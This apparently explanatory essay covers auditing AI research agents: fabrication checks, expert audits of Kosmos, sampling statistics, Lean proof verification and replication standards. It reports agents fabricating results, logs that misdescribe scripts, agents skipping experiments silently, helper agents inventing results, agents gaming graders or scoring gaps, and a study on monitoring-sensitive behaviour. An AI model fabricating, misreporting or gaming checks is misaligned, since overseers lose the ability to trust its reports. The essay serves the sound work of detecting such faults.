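| 500 test mazes | Lines 4 and 5 | The script loads the mazes but never uses them |
| Within 50 steps | Line 9 | A description, which has no effect on what the code does |

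The code never runs a robot through a maze. A hurried reader could miss this because the function has the right name and line 9 describes the same procedure as the report. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) includes a check that the functions named in a report exist in the source files, and `success_rate` would pass it. The paper notes that such checks do not replace an audit of each claim.

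Changing the data would also reveal a problem, since the script prints 84.6 even if the file contains no mazes. But that test would not expose line 5, which drops every maze that has no solution. Line 5 is harmless as long as nothing uses the mazes. If a real simulation replaced line 10, the success rate would cover fewer than 500 mazes, and the report does not mention this. The auditor should therefore read the whole script even after finding a fault as serious as line 10.

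### Papers that link numbers to code

While an agent writes a paper, software can record where each number comes from. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, data-to-paper, which was built on the ChatGPT models of the time. Data-to-paper can produce "data-chained" manuscripts, in which a reader can click on a number and follow links to the table it came from, the output file behind the table, and the lines of code that wrote the file. If the text gives a converted value, another link leads to the formula.

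These links save the auditor most of the second step, but someone still has to judge the analysis. Before they added the links, Ifargan and colleagues let the system choose its own research questions for two simple datasets and vetted the ten resulting papers by hand. The tables in all ten matched the output of the analysis, but two papers had major errors. One drew conclusions that went beyond its data, and the other relied on a faulty analysis.

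The system did worse on a more complex dataset about coronavirus infections among healthcare workers. Without human help, it merged two files incorrectly or mishandled the time intervals, which distorted the data before the analysis began. During another run, a person made about 15 short comments, and the system produced a sound paper. Reading code while the agent writes it may therefore take less work than auditing it afterwards, although someone who helped shape the analysis is no longer an independent auditor.

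### How many claims to check

An auditor who cannot check everything can check a random sample. If a share *p* of all claims is faulty, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one faulty claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance rises steeply as faults become rarer:

| Share of claims that are faulty | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 21.2% (FabScore's overall rate) | 13 |
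| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% (the rate for FARS) | About 750 |

Spot checks are thus a good way to detect frequent faults but a poor way to show that faults are rare. Even 13 checks without a fault are only modest reassurance, because a system with a 10% fault rate would pass them all about a quarter of the time.

The formula assumes that the auditor draws claims from a large collection of papers. Because faults cluster within papers, thirteen checks in a single paper tell the auditor less about the system than thirteen spread across many. Even checking every claim in a paper picked at random from FabScore's sample would find a fabrication only 48% of the time.

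To judge a single paper, the auditor needs to know the chance that a sample of its claims will include a faulty one. Suppose a paper makes 20 claims, four of them faulty, and the auditor checks five of the 20 at random. The chance that all five are sound is 16/20 × 15/19 × 14/18 × 13/17 × 12/16, or about 28%, so the auditor finds a fault 72% of the time. Ten checks raise this to 96%. If only one of the 20 claims is faulty, five checks find it 25% of the time and ten checks 50%.

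All these figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. An auditor who recognises only half of them needs 27 checks instead of 13 at the 21.2% rate. The auditor should always check the paper's main claim and choose the remaining checks at random, since a random sample alone could easily miss that claim.

### The expert audit of Kosmos

Kosmos is Edison Scientific's AI research agent. It analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites code or a paper. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) asked expert scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The team considered these reports representative. The experts marked 79.4% of the statements as supported. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

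| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Each finding in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims, so at this rate about five of them would be wrong.

The experts did not see Kosmos's code. To check statements about data, they wrote their own analysis of the same dataset and compared the results. This is closer to a replication than to a code audit. It kept them from simply accepting a mistake in Kosmos's code, but did not let them locate it. For example, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the brains of mice. The expert found only a weak one that was not statistically significant, and suspected that the agent had "somehow mixed up values for some of the mice", but could not look for the error without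 the code.

The standard was fairly lenient. A statement could count as supported if the expert's analysis confirmed its central idea, even if the exact numbers differed. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict.

The low score for interpretation comes from only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. But Mitchener and colleagues report that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims, and suggest that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology and found support for only one. Reading the code would not catch errors of interpretation, because the agent makes them after the code has run.

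### A reviewer without the expertise

Code that works can still be hard to audit. In a 2025 comment on *faul_sname's Shortform* (2023), a running thread on LessWrong, the user faul_sname observed that language models' code had become harder to read as the models got better at writing code that works. The user compared two versions of a program that finds distances in a network. The version in the style of the original GPT-4 is short and clear, but it ends by using an undefined variable, an error a programmer can spot at once. The version in the newer style almost certainly works, but it is long and hard to follow.

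The same user later ran into this problem with an entire research project in *interpretability*, the study of how AI models work internally. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a machine with one powerful GPU to see whether it could break a *soft prompt* down into a weighted mixture of ordinary English prompts. A soft prompt is a list of numbers that steers a language model as a written instruction would, but people can't read it. The user posted the plan Claude had written in advance. The session lasted about 36 hours, mostly spent on slow training runs, and the user was present for only a couple of those hours.

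When the user began writing up the results, they had a huge amount of output and could not be confident in any of it. Much of the work looked solid in Claude's research log, but when the user checked the log against the scripts, it sometimes had little to do with them. Claude had also skipped obvious follow-up experiments without mentioning it.

The researcher found no mistakes in most of the work they checked, but their spot checks turned up so many surprises that they did not trust the parts they had not checked. They also knew that they were not an expert in everything the project involved and might not recognise a mistake. They concluded that Claude could not do reasonable research with them in charge, because they lacked the skills to evaluate it, and left open whether it could with someone else.

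This is one user's experience with one project, and the user did not say how many scripts they had read, but it shows that an audit can end without a verdict. A finding of no mistakes means much less when the reader expects to have missed some, so an auditor should state which parts of the work they were qualified to judge.

### What an auditor must know

An auditor needs to know the programming language well enough to follow small differences in logic. Suppose a report describes a script that misspells a word in 30% of the spam messages and adds a link to another 30%, which would alter 60% of them. If the code makes the two decisions independently, it alters only 51%, and 9% get both changes. Chen and colleagues included a warning about this distinction in FabScore's instructions because the two versions of the code look almost the same.

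The auditor also needs to know enough statistics to recognise a leaked test set or an unsuitable statistical test, and enough about the subject to see when a result makes no sense. One of the Kosmos experts rejected a claim that carnosine has a specialised role in cell membranes, partly because carnosine dissolves in water. A programmer could have read all of Kosmos's code without noticing this. Few people have all three kinds of knowledge, so a programmer and a specialist may need to do the audit together.

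Auditors make mistakes too, so they should show a paper's authors each suspected fault, with the line number, before publishing it. Dong and colleagues describe a project that re-ran papers from the ICML 2026 conference and had to withdraw its claim that one paper's result was wrong, because the check had compared running times in different units.

### What an audit costs and who could pay

The time an audit takes depends mainly on how much code there is. At an assumed reading speed of 200 lines an hour, a 600-line script takes three hours. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines, which would take 210 hours, or more than five working weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, auditing that run, which lasts at most half a day, would cost $21,000. Redoing its 166 data analyses would take 332 hours, at the two hours each that Mitchener and colleagues assume.

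People who have tried to review agents' work at length report that it takes a long time. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of agents work on theoretical problems for a few weeks and estimated that a full review of the output would take them months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to grade agents' attempts at the same research questions. The study covered only two papers because each review took days and needed an expert on that exact question.

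Ordinary peer review will not provide the labor for a line-by-line audit. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

The team that ran the agent is the most obvious choice to pay for the audit, since the agent saved it time on the research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the output. But a team that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor, so it should name the auditor and publish the findings whatever they are.

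Journals and conferences could pay instead, as the American Economic Association already does for re-running code, and they have more power to get faults corrected. At the STAI-X 2026 conference, where Dong and colleagues tested their system, papers with unresolved problems could not appear in the proceedings. The organisers used an AI agent for the first round of checks, partly because review by people alone takes so many resources.

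A company that plans to act on a result has the strongest reason to pay for an audit, but it may not need a full one. The company with the spam filters mainly needs to know whether the two accuracies are right. If 60 lines of a much longer program produce them, an auditor could read those lines in an afternoon, including the one that skips the 50 unlabelled messages.

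## Can software do the checking?

An AI agent reads code far faster than a person does, so using one as the auditor could save most of the time an audit takes. However, its verdict is a judgement and can be wrong. Proof checkers are much more reliable, but they work only on formal proofs.

### How an AI auditor works

FabScore, which produced the fabrication rates given earlier, works in four stages. It first extracts the claims from a paper, leaving out settings that the paper's author chose, such as the number of training rounds. It then reads the code and saved logs, and runs the code where reading leaves a claim undecided. Finally, it classifies each claim as verified, as one of the three kinds of fabrication, or as one of two kinds of unverifiable claim (no code or too little evidence).

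The agent has to read the code before running it, because running the maze script from the previous section would reproduce its 84.6% without exposing the random numbers visible in the code. To guard against unfair accusations, FabScore's instructions also require the agent to try to regenerate any missing results file with the project's own scripts before it gives a verdict.

In the test by Chen and colleagues described earlier, human experts confirmed 98.6% of the fabrications that FabScore reported with Claude Code and 80.1% of those it reported with Codex. In 54 of the 67 false reports with Codex, FabScore reported a faulty experiment where the experts saw too little evidence to decide.

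These percentages measure *precision*, the share of reported faults that are real. No one has measured FabScore's *recall*, the share of real faults that it reports, because people would first have to find every fault in the papers by hand. Codex found 270 confirmed faults in the same papers, which suggests that the 142 Claude Code found are at most about 53% of the total.

Comparing the two lists could give a better estimate of how many faults the papers contain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. If Codex had found 120 of Claude Code's 142 faults, that would suggest that Codex finds about 85% of all faults and that the papers contain about 320. But if both auditors tend to miss the same faults, this estimate will be too low.

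A fabrication that FabScore reports with Claude Code is very likely to be real, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that a paper is sound.

### What an auditor can tell from the paper alone

The AI reviewers at Agents4Science questioned only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found. They noticed about half of the data fabrications but only 10.2% of the experiment fabrications, which are hard to detect without the code. The comparison favours FabScore because it leaves out any fault that the reviewers caught and FabScore missed.

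In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving the same auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, different amounts of material. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 examples from projects by AI scientist systems, and half of the examples contained the fault. The auditor had to say whether the fault was present, first from the paper alone and then with the execution logs and code as well.

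| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Faulty projects flagged, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87.0% | 42.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 22.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 29.0% |
| Selection of results after seeing them | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67.0% | 27.0% |
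| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

An accuracy of 51.4% is close to chance, since half of the projects had the fault and random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the sound ones, so a flag was very weak evidence of a fault.

Flags are more reliable when the auditor has the logs and code, but false alarms become a problem when faults are less common than in the test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects have a fault. At the overall rates, the auditor would flag about 157 of them along with 240 of the 800 sound projects, so 60% of its flags would be wrong. Of the 603 projects it cleared, 43 would be faulty, or about 7%. The auditor is accurate enough to help decide which projects a person should look at first, but far too unreliable to reject papers automatically.

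A current model might do better, since this one dates from May 2025. But Luo and colleagues told the auditor which fault to look for, and they planted some of the faults themselves. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to spot.

Some fabrications leave signs in the paper itself. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) uses a language model to look for tables whose numbers fit poorly with the text, and reports a high detection rate with few false alarms on its own collection of papers. This is compatible with the near-chance result above because an invented table may contain odd patterns, while the best score from forty runs is a real number. *TAB-AUDIT* recommends using the method to choose papers for manual review and warns that a flag is not evidence of misconduct.

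### Agents that reproduce papers

Other projects use agents to assess whole studies. *The Story Is Not the Science* (Bai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates interpretability research by running its code, and *REPRO-Bench* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can judge the reproducibility of social science papers. Chen and colleagues consider both too coarse to show why a particular result fails to reproduce.

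A single score can hide a serious fault. In *AutoReproduce* (2025), where agents write code to reproduce published experiments, a language model picks five key points and gives the code up to 20 marks for each. The model is told to ignore comments in the code, since a comment can describe a step that the program never carries out. Code with full marks on four points and 5 out of 20 on the fifth would score 85 out of 100, even if the fifth point was how to calculate the main result.

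*ScientistOne* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, avoids this by reporting several checks separately. One check re-runs the submitted code with the benchmark's official scoring program, and another compares the code with the method described in the paper. In one case, a paper reported a score of 3,311 and the re-run averaged 3,214, which was only 3% lower but just outside the permitted margin. The second check found that the code used a completely different algorithm from the one in the paper. In another case, the reported score of 0.697 passed the re-run, but the code exploited a gap between what the scoring program checked and what the benchmark was meant to measure.

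The choice of auditor also affects how many papers pass. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two AI judges on a sample of agent-written papers. Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order, but one passed twice as many papers as the other. Readers can therefore learn little from a statement that a paper "passed an AI audit" unless it includes the model, its instructions and the threshold for passing.

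### Judging whether research is any good

Whether a script skips 50 messages is a question of fact, and an auditor can point to the line of code responsible. It takes a different kind of judgement to decide whether an experiment was worth doing or could answer its question. FabScore could verify every number in the LessWrong experiment on planted notes without detecting that the experiment lacked a crucial control condition.

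Models have so far been poor at this kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

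The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Most models, including some that do very well on other hard tasks, scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there are so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

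The gap may be due to the test as well as the models. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. When both addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web.

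A larger test had a similar result. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to the ICLR conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The models were persistently too optimistic about whether the proposed methods would work. An agent with that bias is poorly suited to judging whether its own experiment, or another agent's, supports the conclusion.

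### Auditors from the same model family

An auditor built on the same family of models as the agent it checks may miss the same faults as the agent. As the first section described, models are more likely to accept wrong answers they wrote themselves, and even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues used a Claude model to audit papers, some of them by earlier Claude models. But they did not measure missed faults, so their results cannot show whether the auditor was more lenient with those papers.

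*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* reports an anecdote in which Fable 5 made the three unsupported claims described earlier while helping to review a study of Fable 5. This was one session, and a different model might have made the same claims.

A proper test would have at least two models audit both their own code and each other's. Suppose the results, invented here, were as follows:

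| Share of faults found | In code by model A | In code by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 60% | 75% |
| Auditor B | 70% | 65% |

Auditor A's results alone would be misleading, because B's faults may be easier to find. Averaging across both auditors removes that problem. On average, the models find 62.5% of the faults in their own code and 72.5% of those in the other's, which suggests a penalty of ten percentage points for auditing one's own work. Adding a second model from each developer would show whether the penalty extends to the whole model family.

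The faults should be ones that the models made unprompted and people later found, since planted faults may not resemble the ones that models overlook. The researchers should also count the faults that both auditors miss. If each auditor misses 30% of the faults and their errors are independent, 9% will get past both. If 20% get past both, the second auditor adds much less than its own score suggests.

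Even an auditor from another family could lose its value if developers train agents to satisfy it. Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a training signal to discourage fabrication. That may well make code more faithful, but it would also reward agents for faults that FabScore misses. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) offers the opinion that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra already tends to aim for what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Journals could reduce this risk by using auditors that developers cannot train against.

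### How Lean accepts a proof without trusting its author

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. An author can find a proof by any method, including asking an AI model. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules.

For example, an odd number has the form 2*k* + 1. An author can prove that its square is also odd by showing that the square equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1. If an AI model mistakenly writes 2*k*² + *k* in the brackets, the two sides no longer match and Lean rejects the proof, even if the accompanying explanation is convincing.

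A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, but had not seen one try without being asked. The official Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, still classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with external tools.

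The main protection is to run several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. One of the newest, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if the set theory behind it is consistent. Bugs in the software that translates con-leche into machine instructions could still cause errors, so its developers wrote a second version in another programming language.

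### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for a code audit, one person would need 85,000 hours, or more than 40 working years, to read the proof.

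The Lean community needed about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the statement in Mathlib and found them identical.
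4. The proof is valid. Lean's official kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted it.

The checkers worked on the exported file, which contains the proof as data and cannot run any code. That prevents the kind of failure that misled Sakana AI, whose test programs shared memory with the code they were testing.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes logs, digital fingerprints of the files and the commands for repeating the checks. The checks covered five theorems, including an extension of the hypothesis to a family of related functions. One independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, accepted it in just over three, both on large machines. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this as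 "declined", which an outsider could easily have mistaken for a rejection.

Claude was involved in much of the checking as well as in the proof. It wrote con-leche and con-leche's consistency proof under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland used Claude Code to run the checks. This overlap matters much less here than in an ordinary audit, where it would be a serious weakness, because the verdict does not depend on Claude's opinion. The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, other people's kernels accepted the proof of the hypothesis, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

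### What people must still read

Lean can verify that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. An example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

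People would notice that mistake because they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If an author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of the theorem.

A reader therefore has to check the statement and every definition it uses. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes a few lines and the definitions come from Mathlib. Other theorems require far more reading. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's exceptional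 cases.

Readers should also compare the formal statement with the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not said the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

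The last thing to check is the list of *axioms*, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the desired theorem to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean can print the axioms that any theorem depends on, and Sutherland found that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only the three standard ones.

### Why experiments have no equivalent

A formal proof contains everything its conclusion depends on, apart from the axioms and the rules of logic. An experiment's conclusion also depends on events outside the computer. In the spam comparison, someone had to collect the messages and label them correctly, and no kernel can check whether they did.

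Lean could still help with the code. Someone could write a formal requirement that B's accuracy equal the number of correct labels divided by 1,000. No one could prove that the agent's script meets it, because the script divides by 950. But if the agent wrote the requirement and defined accuracy as the share of *labelled* messages that B got right, the faulty script would pass. A person would still have to read the requirement and notice the word "labelled".

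Even a perfect requirement would cover only the calculation. Someone still has to test both classifiers on new messages to find out which will work better on next year's email.

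## What does replication require beyond checking the original code?

Suppose the spam agent corrects its script, an auditor finds no other fault, and classifier B still scores higher than A on the 1,000 test messages. Even so, B could be worse than A at filtering next year's email.

### How correct code can support a false claim

The simplest cause is chance. If two filters are each right 90% of the time and each labels its own sample of 1,000 messages, their scores will differ by at least a percentage point almost half the time.

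The risk grows when an agent makes many attempts and reports only the successes. Suppose a method has no benefit, but each attempt has a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one spurious success is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one spurious success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 40 | 87% |

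Attempts on the same data tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figures are usually lower. But when Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, they found that agents do select in this way.

Retesting the agent's reported success once on new data removes most of the problem. A useless method has only a 5% chance of appearing to work again, so it passes both stages about 3% of the time (0.64 × 0.05). If the second team also makes 20 attempts and reports the best, the figure rises to 41% (0.64 × 0.64).

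A weak baseline can make a method look good even when luck plays no part. In one project run by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent studying ways to steer a language model's persona found that its main claim no longer held when it gave a rival method the same training budget. Reading the earlier code would not have shown this, because the comparison had not yet been run.

The measure may also be wrong for the research question. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post with three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that agents told to raise a score often misunderstood the task's purpose.

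Repeating a flawed measurement only reproduces the flaw. *Replication of Koorndijk (2025)* repeated an experiment in which a language model's willingness to comply depended on labels that hinted at monitoring, which could mean that the model was behaving strategically. The replication found a larger difference in the same direction. But when meaningless labels replaced the originals, the difference shrank or disappeared in most models. The strategic explanation therefore did not hold up, and the models may simply have been reacting to familiar words.

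### The requirements

A replication starts with a written claim and a criterion for success, both fixed before any results are known. For example, a claim comparing two email classifiers, A and B, could be "On new company email, B's accuracy is at least one percentage point higher than A's, counting a missing label as wrong." "B is better" would be too vague.

The second team then needs new data or, if the data cannot change, new random seeds. New seeds can show whether B's advantage depended on a lucky training run, but testing whether it extends to other people's email requires new messages.

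The team needs enough of those messages to detect the reported effect. Suppose that on 10% of messages, one classifier is right and the other is wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 3.2 percentage points at the usual 5% threshold, the team needs about 760 messages. If the true advantage is half as large, it needs about 3,060. Planning for the smaller effect is wise, because selection inflates reported results. A team that tested only 100 messages would miss a real advantage of 3.2 points more than four times in five, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence against it.

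In the strictest test, the replication team writes its code using only the description of the method. Copying the original script may also copy its bugs, and even a quick look at it can pass on a mistaken assumption. If the description leaves something out, the team should ask the authors and publish their answer. Once the team has its own result, it can compare the two programs, which may explain any disagreement between the results.

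Whoever scores the results should not know which condition produced them. In the spam comparison, the people who decide whether a message is spam should not see either classifier's answer. This blinding matters more when scoring takes judgement, as it did in the LessWrong experiment described earlier, where the scorers knew the hypothesis.

Finally, the team has to publish the result even if the replication fails, and the original authors have to report their own failed attempts. Three manuscripts from The AI Scientist v2 went through review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can interpret that success because they know about the other two. Kirgis and colleagues point out that generating papers is cheap, so a developer could submit many and report only the acceptances.

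### What an AI agent could do

An agent could carry out much of this work, but only if other people control what it can see and change:

| Requirement | What an agent could do | What would keep the attempt independent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and criterion fixed in advance | Draft both | A person approves them and stores them where the agent cannot edit them |
| Fresh data or seeds | Change the seeds or find new public data | Someone else holds the test answers and returns only scores |
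| Enough runs | Calculate the number and carry them out | The agent cannot stop early or add runs after seeing a result |
| Code from the description alone | Write it | The agent has no access to the original code, results or log |
| Blind scoring | Score outputs with the conditions removed | A different model, or a person, does the scoring |
| Publication of failures | Write up every attempt | Software logs and releases each attempt automatically |

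The agent often cannot collect new data itself. It can download another public email dataset, but it cannot recruit patients or grow cells without access to a clinic or laboratory.

Even on a clean machine, an agent may reproduce the original paper's answer or code if the paper was in its training data. A copy of the model that did the first study may also misread the description in the same way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on AI safety could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Because models often make the same mistakes, at least one replication of an important result should come from people or from a very different system.

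### Searching for ways a claim could fail

Fa and Culjak, whose two agents reached opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression, want agents to spend more effort trying to refute claims. They argue that success in software does not carry over to empirical science. A coding agent can run each version of a program against tests, and every failure rules out some wrong programs. But when an agent has a fixed dataset, trying other samples, adjustments and models tends to increase the number of plausible explanations. Only new experiments can rule out large groups of them.

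Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard for claims that agents help to produce without an experiment. A result would be incomplete until it came with the best available attempt to refute it. The agent might look for a hidden common cause, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice on which the finding depends. Journals would require a runnable analysis, and reviewers could direct their own agents to break the main claim. Fa and Culjak say that lack of time is now a much weaker excuse for skipping such checks than it used to be, because an agent that can produce an analysis with very little effort can produce a refutation just as easily.

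Their main example of existing work is POPPER, a 2025 system in which agents design a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail. POPPER converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. If each test is valid given the ones before it, the e-values can be multiplied, and their running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 when there is no effect. Three tests with e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 give a product of 24, which is above 20. The agent cannot drop the second test, even though it halves the evidence for the hypothesis.

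Fa and Culjak cite a comparison in which POPPER did about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in a fraction of the time. But POPPER only analyses existing databases, and one of its documented errors was accepting a genetic effect that did not exist.

The contrast between software and data analysis is useful but overstated. Tests rule out wrong programs only if the tests are right, and the engineering agents described in the first section wrote tests that repeated their own mistakes. Data analysis can also expose a weak claim without a new experiment. Anyone who saw the two vitamin D results side by side would know that the link was fragile. In AI research, an experiment is often a program, so an agent can run new ones, as the persona agent did. The contrast fits best when an agent has a fixed set of observations and cannot collect more.

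An agent that searches for failures can also mislead. Suppose an effect is real and each of 20 independent checks has an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that all 20 detect it is about 1%, so an agent that reports only failures will almost always have one to report. Such agents should therefore choose their checks in advance and report every result, as the second team in a replication does.

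### Grading by the original authors

Some flaws are obvious only to people who know the question well. Kirgis and colleagues use a method they call *shadow evaluation*, in which researchers grade an agent's attempt at the question their own unpublished paper addresses. The agent cannot look up or remember the findings, so it has the independence a replication needs. But a shadow evaluation is not a replication, because the agent has no existing claim to test.

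The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One examined how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data in a table differ from what a model expects. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and web access.

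The persona paper scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. They found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught all of them.

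The graders objected mainly to the choice of evidence and the conclusions. Both agents began with ideas that the graders considered reasonable, then abandoned them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". An agent with the same habits might, when replicating someone else's study, declare a true claim false after too few runs.

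Expert judgement was most valuable for deciding which flaws mattered. AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms as the experts, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of both papers.

Experts can be wrong about why an agent failed. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs and still disagreed about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they couldn't let go of an early idea. The Arcadia Impact post reports that one run can produce a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and that researchers who read through them often form false impressions.

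Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, since an agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would fail both tests a quarter of the time. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They did not grade a human-written paper under the same conditions, so it is unclear how harsh they were. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A fairer test would mix agents' papers with human ones and hide who wrote each.

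Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and disclose that some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although this agent found a dataset with real changes over time or place instead of relying on artificial ones. Stronger models have come out since. The team released the graders' reviews, the agents' code and the logs, so outsiders can judge the persona project for themselves. For the project on tables, it withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs because the original paper was not yet public.

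### Testing on benchmarks the agents never saw

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The ten behaviours included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each behaviour, five agents proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. Expert grading is too slow to cover hundreds of methods, so the evaluation relied mainly on tests hidden from the agents.

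A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. An improvement from 60% to 70%, for example, would close a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

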